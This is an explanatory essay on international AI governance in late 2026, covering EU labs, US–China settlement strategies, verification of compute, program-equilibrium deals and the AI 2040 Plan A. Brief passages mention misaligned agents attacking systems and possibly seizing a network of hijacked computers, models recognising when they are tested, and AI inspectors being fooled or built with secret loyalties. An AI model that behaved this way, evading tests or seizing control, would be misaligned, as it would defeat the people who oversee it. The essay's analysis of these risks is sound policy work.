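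A joint project would still concentrate power and reduce innovation to some degree, as Davidson and Hadshar feared centralisation would. MacAskill tentatively prefers a joint project to a purely American one, to regulated private companies and to a project under the UN. He has become more hesitant since first drafting the plan, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, and either would leave the project less to do.

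### What governments have done by late 2026

No group of states has set up a project with a monopoly on AGI. The nearest thing to a shared laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on December 2, 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The non-profit laboratory will combine public computing time with private money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding exceeds €1 billion and that work should start in the second quarter of 2027.

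EFAI shares research and computing power but doesn't restrict what anyone else may build. It is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese companies. At the Paris summit where governments launched it, French president Emmanuel Macron said Europe had no choice but to accelerate and could "win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. If it succeeds, it will add one more frontier developer.

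The European Commission has also offered €10 billion towards seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes private investors will add €20 billion (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The Commission's 2025 plan linked these "gigafactories" to the ambition behind CERN, according to AIwire (2025). The researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argue in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) that spreading investment in computing across Europe isn't enough. They want a single independent research centre with long-term public funding.

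In a separate competition, the EU chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reported in June. The prize was access to at most 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to FCT's *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*.

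All of this is small compared with the American companies. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, puts EFAI's computing power at 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is right, it is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, roughly a ninth of the number in one planned gigafactory. Anthropic alone has committed to buy $895 billion of compute, several hundred times EFAI's initial budget.

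## Using a lead to reach a settlement with rivals

A project shared by allies would still leave China outside, with its own AI programme. Some people therefore see a lead in AI as something the leading states could trade for an agreement that ends the race, instead of using it to dominate. The path would be close to unipolar among states, but it would end with several secure powers under terms that the leader had mostly written.

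### Four steps and how each can fail

The leader has to gain a lead, protect it, offer rivals a share of the benefits and some security, and settle the terms while it is still ahead.

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on Epoch's index, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. However, racing to widen the lead uses up time that could go to safety, and a lead in model capability may not be the one that matters. Bauschard points out that the United States could have the best model while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. China would then see little reason to settle.

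Protecting the lead requires closing the routes by which rivals catch up, which are still open. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing restricted chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which American law allows because it limits selling the chips but not using them remotely. Anthropic, which reports both cases, also accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fake accounts to train their models on American models' answers.

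The US government may loosen the chip controls itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as divided between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them, and predicts an outcome in between. If the government trades access to chips for concessions on tariffs or soybeans, it can't offer the same access later in return for an AI settlement.

The leader then has to offer something worth having, such as medicines, access to its models, chips or a share of the profits. Security is harder to offer, because only the leader's own restraint can guarantee that it won't use its AI to disarm the rival or bring down the rival's government.

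Finally, the leader has to agree to terms when it would rather wait. A government that is nine months ahead may expect a better deal once it is 18 months ahead. But it loses leverage if its lead shrinks, and it may no longer want a deal if its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage. The rival can foresee this, which is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe.

### What a rival would choose

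Suppose that everything China could hope for from AI is worth 100 to it. The United States offers a settlement worth 40. If it breaks its word once nobody can stop it, China gets only 5. If China thinks there is a probability q that the United States will keep its word, accepting is worth

40q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 35q.

If China races instead, there is a 20% risk of an AI disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Without a disaster, China has a 25% chance of catching up, which is worth 60, and otherwise ends up with 10. Racing is therefore worth 0.8 × (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10) = 18. Sabotage has a 40% chance of keeping the two countries level, which is worth 50; a 50% chance of failing, which leaves China with 10; and a 10% chance of leading to war, which is worth −50. It is therefore worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 20.

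| China's belief that the promise will hold | Accept | Race | Sabotage | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36.5 | 18 | 20 | Accept |
| 50% | 22.5 | 18 | 20 | Accept, narrowly |
| 30% | 15.5 | 18 | 20 | Sabotage |
| 10% | 8.5 | 18 | 20 | Sabotage |

China accepts only if it puts the chance above 43%. The offer is the same in every row, and so is the lead.

In this illustrative example, raising the offer from 40 to 60 lowers the level of trust China needs from 43% to 27%. Delivering half of the original 40 at the start, in a form the United States can't take back, has a larger effect. Accepting is then worth 20 + 20q, so China should accept however little it trusts the United States. The early delivery could be chips installed in China or a key to a shared kill switch. But anything China can't lose also helps it if it cheats.

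A larger lead makes China's alternatives to a settlement worse, but it can also make the leader's promise less credible. Suppose it cuts China's chance of catching up to 5% and its chance of successful sabotage to 20%, with failure now at 70%. Racing is then worth 10 and sabotage 12, so China needs only 20% confidence in the promise to accept. But a leader that far ahead has less to fear from breaking its word. If China's confidence drops to 15%, accepting is worth about 10, and China still chooses sabotage.

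There are some signs of how much rivals trust each other now. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. His opinion isn't government policy. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a forum essay, makes distrust easy to understand by asking American readers to imagine that China's public models are about six months ahead of America's and that the United States has few informants left to find out about China's secret ones. In that situation, Washington would probably not rely on a Chinese promise.

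### An "entente" of democracies

Amodei proposed a version of this strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from autocracies. It would then combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the offer would go to a growing group of countries that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei hoped the coalition's adversaries would eventually find themselves better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

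The same commentary also aims to use AI to defeat censorship and so help democratise autocratic societies. This weakens the offer, because the Chinese Communist Party would be giving up its best chance of defending itself in return for benefits from a coalition that hoped to end its rule. Amodei's adversaries might reasonably value the offer at much less than 40.

The physicist Max Tegmark attacks the whole idea in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He notes that some supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that it is against American security interests whatever one's politics. One obvious weakness is that the coalition has to control the AI it builds. If it can't, it can neither threaten its rivals nor offer them benefits, and its lead only means that it loses control of AI before they do.

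Anthropic's May 2026 paper makes the lead the main goal. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. The lead attracts allies and talent, which extend it further, and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Huawei and Alibaba win customers in poorer countries by offering cheap systems that are good enough. Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line.

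Anthropic claims in the paper that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the American lead is large. It thinks a close race would make governments reluctant to regulate. It also cites weak safety practices in China, where only three of 13 leading AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

But the paper says much more about gaining and protecting a lead than about what Beijing would receive in a deal. Anthropic also calls an overwhelming advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". That may be true once the advantage exists, but Powell's condition implies that the danger comes earlier, while the gap is opening. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that aggressive American efforts to hold China back could trigger a conflict and prevent a global safety framework. Anthropic would also profit from several measures it recommends, since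 they would restrict its competitors and make its models harder to copy.

### Spending the lead on a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that democracies instead use their lead as time to slow down. His reasons were that AI's growing role in building AI had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

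He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now that models can deceive and hack, he expects an extra year or two of study to greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which governments and companies could take in any order:

- Embedded evaluators, like those METR now has at Anthropic, verify that companies keep any promise to slow down.
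- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei wants any slowdown democracies make by themselves to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If democracies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the same risks with less care, and perhaps be able to dominate them militarily.

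Amodei wants a year or two, but the lead is seven to nine months. Unless China also slows down, the United States can get the remaining time only by lengthening its lead, so Amodei asks Washington to stop sales to China of powerful chips and the equipment to make them. The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper would be about enough. But the measures that would lengthen the lead also make China less likely to cooperate. China's commerce ministry criticised the September essay within days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the reaction alongside Amodei's request for tighter chip controls.

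Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual slowdown. Such a threat lowers the value of racing but doesn't make American promises more believable, so China might accept a deal and then look for a way out of it.

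Other critics disagree about which way the plan errs. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks the plan gives away too much. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks this large need rules that reach beyond one coalition, and proposes that a body with wider legitimacy certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Shultz objects that Amodei assumes, without evidence, that Chinese developers don't care about losing control of AI. Bauschard finds the essay contradictory because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of the state whenever he discusses China.

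The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), keeps the three steps and adds an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

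Amodei's step towards China combines talks on AI safety with unchanged export controls, so it offers Beijing little of the incentive he described in 2024. Some cooperation has begun anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing at talks in September. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The US lead over China was well under a year at the time, so modest agreements, at least, don't seem to require the commanding advantage that Anthropic wants.

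### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

A country can slow down safely for longer if its rival depends on copying it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. *America First*, a newsletter post, suggests this might make a treaty unnecessary, but calls the idea speculation until somebody measures how much Chinese progress comes from American models.

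How long the United States could slow down before losing its lead depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its speed. If China's progress is independent, China catches up in 14 months. If half of it comes from American models, China slows to three-quarters speed and needs 28 months.

Parrack (2026), in Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would endanger the United States. Companies would keep deploying AI but would face a limit, such as a cap on the compute they use for research. He concludes that the United States could do this safely because, although its research lead is only a few months, its compute lead is several years, at about nine to one.

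The nine-to-one figure compares countries, but a leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed when both companies have equally capable AI, which implies that doubling compute makes research a little over 40% faster.

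An American company could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its own compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company, or 57% of its own, its lead would still grow by about five months a year.

Parrack also compares how many AI workers each country could run. In this example, China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China puts half of its unit into research and the United States puts in the same amount, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If three American companies each matched China's research separately, the ratio would be 15 to one. Even with models no better than China's, the United States could field several AI defenders for every attacker.

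He adds that slowing down may not delay progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had argued earlier that the cost of safety is too small to decide the race. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise erase the lead overnight by stealing them.

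One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. If the leading American company had a quarter of its country's compute, it would still be ahead, with 2.25 times as much compute as China, though its speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

Failing export controls would be a more serious problem. If China tripled its compute, the American company's 3.5-fold compute advantage would shrink to about 1.2-fold, and its research would be only 8% faster. The argument therefore depends on export controls, which Rhodium Group expects Washington to enforce only partly. There is some room for error, since Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

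The remaining objection is that the United States could lose its lead by accident. At 1.9 times China's speed, it could close a three-month gap in a little over three months. But that speed assumes the two countries have equally capable AI, and if China had moved ahead, it would have better automated researchers. American officials would also have to notice quickly that they had fallen behind, and the most important Chinese systems might be secret.

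Even if Parrack is right, his argument solves a problem only for the United States, because China would see a US compute lead that survives a slowdown as leaving it in the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. The lead would give the United States something valuable to offer, though, since the United States could sell China chips in stages as China kept its side of an agreement.

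### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tried to turn a technological lead into a settlement once before. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed approaching Moscow directly. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if Americans negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

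In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Robert Oppenheimer gave the group technical advice. The authority would spread the plants among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and time to react.

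President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, and Baruch added tougher terms. Under the version he took to the United Nations on June 14, 1946, countries that broke the rules would face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months. He also wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

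The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveys and inspectors and give up its programme while the Americans still had bombs. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the United States would have kept its weapons and learned where Soviet mines and factories were. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country shouldn't "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world couldn't arm against it. This precaution was reasonable, but it made the offer unattractive to the Soviet Union.

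Moscow had a good alternative as well. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and spies had given him the design of the American plutonium bomb. In terms of the example, his trust was low and his chance of catching up was high. The American threat was also weaker than it looked, because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe.

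US officials overestimated how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good uranium and the United States and Britain were buying up supplies elsewhere. But the Soviets found ore in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA's best guess for its date was still mid-1953.

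Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to accept international control, and to threaten war if necessary. In 1950 the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he talked publicly about bombing Soviet atomic sites. Truman told the country that year that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

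Moral revulsion was one reason the United States did not use its atomic monopoly against the Soviet Union, but there were also military reasons. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender. The monopoly was never clearly a decisive strategic advantage. A leader in AI might have a more usable weapon, such as a cyberattack that disabled a rival's data centres without killing anyone, and would then be more tempted to use it.

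The parallel with AI is closest on trust and timing. Proposals to keep American chip controls in place while China agrees to limits repeat Baruch's order of steps, and a government that counts on a long lead could repeat Groves's mistake about uranium. The parallel is weaker on benefits, because AI is already valuable and could become far more so, while in 1946 atomic energy had produced no commercial electricity and Baruch had little to offer except safety from the bomb. Unlike Stalin's Soviet Union, China still depends on foreign chips, but it is less than one year behind, while the Soviet Union was four.

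A bargain like the one Amodei proposed eventually worked with countries other than the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme offered them civilian nuclear technology from 1953, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Most of these countries had no bomb programme to give up. The Soviet Union, the most important rival, accepted limits on its long-range missiles only in 1972, after it had roughly caught up with the United States.

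## Agreements that AI could help verify, enforce or turn into a merger

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 partly because satellites let each count the other's launch silos. An AI agreement would need checks as good as these, and it would have to last while the balance of power changed. AI might help with both. In the most ambitious proposals, rivals build a single AI that serves them all, which lets them act as one without conquest.

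### What states can check

Chips are the easiest thing to count because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so states can estimate how many exist and ask each other to account for them. A data centre with 100,000 such chips draws about 140 megawatts including cooling, as much as 100,000 American homes, and the building and its power lines are visible in satellite images. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in data centres large enough for states to declare.

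Finding out what the chips are doing takes more work. In one method, a device on the network cables records fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the data going in and out. The developer later hands over the programs it claims to have run, and inspectors rerun a random sample in a data centre that both sides trust. The developer lied if the results don't match the fingerprints. If a banned training run made up 1% of the recorded work, inspectors who reran 300 random pieces would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and they would not see most of the developer's secrets.

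States could also require data centres to use slow links between small groups of chips, which would make frontier training impractical but still let them sell AI services. Thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly to train a large model, but they exchange far less when serving customers.

Other things are much harder to check:

- A better algorithm can reduce the compute a model needs without changing anything a satellite or a chip count would show.
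- Automated researchers look much like paying customers from outside, since both consist of many copies of a model answering requests.
- A stolen copy of a model's weights fits on a few disks.
- Chips that companies sold before the agreement may already be in places nobody has declared.

A secret project might collect the undeclared chips. Suppose it had 1% of the world's compute and the largest open project had 25%. If Parrack's estimate of how research speed depends on compute holds across a gap that large, the secret project would move at about a fifth of the open project's full speed. It would lose a race against the open project at full speed, but it could overtake one that a treaty had stopped or slowed to a tenth of that speed. Strict agreements therefore need better detection than mild ones.

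### Readiness and cost

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. These are security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. If each had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, all six together would have a 98% chance. But engineers have not yet built or stress-tested some of the technology.

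The cost looks small. Rodriguez and Cox put it at single-digit billions of dollars for the first hardware, then 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion data centre. Time is the tighter constraint, because Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He wants companies to set up divisions to build monitoring devices, kits that limit data centres to serving customers, and auditing tools that protect privacy.

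AI could do some of the inspecting. A human inspector who reads a rival's source code will remember it, so states are reluctant to let one in. An AI inspector could read the code, report only whether it broke the rules, and then be deleted. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using models as go-betweens in this way. But both states would have to trust the model, and a developer with a copy could practise writing code that fooled it.

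### Agents that can read each other's code

Inspections can show that a rival is complying now, but not that it will comply after it has grown stronger. Fearon describes this as a commitment problem. If AI agents made decisions for states and could read each other's programs, a state could write a promise into its agent's program, where its rival's agent could check it.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each decide whether their state races or holds back:

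| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A races** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that led the two firms to replace their staff, so both agents race and get 1. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz lets each player submit a program that can read the other's. Suppose A submits this program: "If the other program is word for word the same as this one, hold back. Otherwise, race." If B submits the same text, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A races and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, even though they choose only once and no court enforces the deal.

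Requiring the programs to match word for word is fragile, because one extra space would make two friendly programs race. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent that, instead of comparing texts, holds back if it can prove that the other agent will hold back against it. Two such agents cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

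To see why, let P be the statement "both agents hold back". If a proof of P existed, each agent would find it and hold back, which would make P true. The agents can prove this by reading the code. By Löb's theorem (1955), any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both agents find it and hold back. Critch later extended the result to agents that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, which is all a real computer can do.

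Small changes in the rule can reverse the outcome. *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers an agent that holds back unless it can prove that the other will race. Two copies of this agent race against each other, even though its rule sounds more trusting. The argument is the same, with P now standing for "both agents race".

Deals between programs that can read each other's code can still be unfair. Tennenholtz showed that such programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself, which here is 1. Suppose A's program insists on racing 40% of the time while B always holds back. A then averages 3.8 and B 1.8, and B would still rather accept than get 1. Each side therefore has reason to commit to a greedy demand before the other does, a danger Kokotajlo described in a 2019 essay on "commitment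 races". If both commit to incompatible demands, they end up racing.

Researchers also can't use the weights of today's frontier AI agents to prove how they will behave. States could instead test copies of each other's agents in simulated crises, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. States would also need to know that the agent they had tested was the one in use, and that no official could overrule or replace it.

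### Merging instead of fighting

Two powers could go further and build one AI that pursues a weighted mixture of their aims, as misaligned AI systems might do with each other. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100. Power A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 30% of the value. A can then expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 from fighting, and power B can expect 28. If they merge instead, any division of the full 100 that gives A between 42 and 72, such as 60 to 40, is better for both than war.

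An ordinary treaty could divide things in the same way, but one side might break it after growing stronger. An AI that ran both sides' armed forces and that neither side could alter would keep to the original terms.

The gains can be larger if the two sides want different things. Suppose A values Earth at 80 and space at 20, while B values Earth at 20 and space at 80. If the AI gives Earth to A and space to B, each gets 80. If it instead gives A 60% of each and B 40%, A gets only 60 and B only 40.

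Setting the weights is harder than it looks. Suppose the AI maximises

0.6 × (A's satisfaction) + 0.4 × (B's satisfaction).

If each unit of resources adds the same amount to either side's satisfaction, the AI gives everything to A, because a unit counts for 0.6 with A and only 0.4 with B. B would have done better by fighting. If satisfaction instead grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, the AI gives A 60 percent and B 40 percent. The two governments would therefore have to agree on how to measure satisfaction as well as on the weights.

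Disagreements about facts also complicate such agreements. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, showed that when two parties hold different beliefs, the best joint plan shifts weight towards whichever party predicts events better. Suppose they start with equal weights, and A gives some event an 80% chance while B gives it 40%. A's weight rises to two-thirds if the event happens, and B's rises to three-quarters if it doesn't. Both accept this at the start because each expects to be right, but a government that proved badly wrong could permanently lose most of its influence.

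Hidden aims would also make agreement harder. If B's share is space, which it secretly values at 80 out of 100, it can claim to value Earth and space equally. Its share then appears to be worth only 50, and it can demand part of Earth as compensation. Inspectors might one day be able to determine an AI's aims from its weights, but they can't check a government's aims this way.

Neither side would want the other to build the system, since the builder could build in a secret loyalty. They could train it together, each inspecting the data and the code, but a mistake that both missed would put a misaligned AI in control of everything, with no rival left to contain it. In the 60–40 example, merging is better than certain war as long as the chance of misalignment is below 30%. But few rivals face certain war. If the alternative is keeping the same shares with a 15% chance of war, merging is worthwhile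 only if the chance of misalignment is below 4.5%.

If the weight given to each side's aims reflects who would win a war, each side has a reason to arm before negotiating, and the prospect of a merger could speed up the race it was meant to end. Weights based on population would avoid this, but China has about four times as many people as the United States, so Washington would refuse. Countries outside the deal would get only what the two powers chose to give them. Citizens might do no better, since governments would decide which aims to put into the AI. The result would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton and would be very hard to undo.

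### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a less drastic arrangement, called Plan A, in which the powers stay separate but verify each other's conduct. It is a scenario by the group behind *AI 2027*, which predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario has these steps:

- In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race, about a year before AI would have fully automated AI research. Other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain later join.
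- Each country regulates its own companies, while the others verify what those companies do.
- Companies publish all their AI research. Dozens of them, in several countries, catch up with the frontier.
- The economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Countries limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading the permits.
- In the mid-2030s development pauses at AI that outperforms top human experts. Researchers use it to work on alignment, and the pause can continue for as long as they need.
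- Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Plan A combines a controlled pace with many leaders at every level. Kokotajlo thinks publishing research would also reduce abuses of power, because people could see what values a company was putting into its AI. But a secret project could copy every published advance without paying for the research. The authors work through a case in which China hides a data centre under a hydroelectric dam, and they expect the attempt to fail.

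The unusual part of Plan A is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries would put new data centres where the other side can destroy them if the deal collapses. Without this, a long pause would normally become more dangerous each year because the world would keep building data centres. If compute doubled annually, a race that restarted after five years would begin with 32 times as much. By Parrack's estimate, stretched well beyond the range he used it for, research would then run nearly six times as fast. Unlike sabotage-based deterrence, which threatens a rival's project without its consent, Plan A would have both sides agree to be vulnerable.

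The AI Futures Project's announcement presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, but calls it "plausible enough to aim for". According to Rodriguez and Cox, the project puts the chance that governments adopt the plan or something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do, but defends the plan as better than the alternatives. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 4% to 17% that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

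### Who settles a dispute?

The most damaging criticism of Plan A is that it has detailed rules for monitoring compute but almost none for settling disputes. In one part of the scenario, countries stop a training method because a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. A critic objected that this leaves governments to threaten each other until one gives way. If neither side does, the next step is to destroy a large part of both economies. Before signing, a government would want to know what steps come between the threats and that destruction.

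The critic also doubted that the threat would work like nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and everyone knows what a launch means, but detecting a forbidden intelligence explosion would depend on the judgement of experts who often disagree. A state might therefore fear that its rival would use the threat for some other purpose, or by mistake.

The threat is also balanced only if both sides depend on AI to the same degree. Suppose two economies each produce 100, and AI does 60% of the work in one and 40% in the other. If both lost their AI, they would produce 40 and 60. The less dependent country would then have a 50% lead, so it might be tempted to trigger the collapse on purpose.

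The authors replied that even with so little structure, Plan A would be much better than the present situation, and they invited critics to suggest a better procedure. That is a reasonable argument that the plan would be an improvement, but it doesn't make the plan easier to sign. A voting rule is hard to find because neither the United States nor China would let the other, or a group of smaller countries, outvote it. Shared projects have the same problem.

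The critic also expected China to see little need for such an invasive deal, since it trails in AI by only months and leads in robots, batteries and electricity. The authors agreed that China would have less reason to want a deal if it was catching up, but noted that the United States would then have more. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because slowing American research would also slow China's.

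The plan would also reduce privacy. Governments could monitor nearly all use of AI in an economy that ran on it, and the plan bans advanced open-weight models that people could run on their own machines. It promises that some services won't keep users' data, but the devices that protect the deal against cheating don't enforce that promise. One reader of the announcement doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave AI in private hands. If it nationalised the companies, the plan's dozens of competing developers would disappear.

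### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The real negotiations are much more modest. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September, in what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI. On the day of the Washington summit, President Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Hours later, Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control.

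The summit set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' statements. The American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese one keeps the ordinary term.

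In November Bessent said the two governments also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the main result on AI was an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement, which Bessent described afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not describe any way to verify it, and a software update could remove a requirement for human approval.

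Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The move addresses the gap in American law that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly used. Tighter controls could lengthen the American lead, but Xi's government wants them loosened, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes chips as a continuing source of friction.

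| | Plan A | United States and China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI development | Joint limits, with a pause in the mid-2030s | No agreed limit |
| Research | Companies publish everything | Governments expect to share testing methods |
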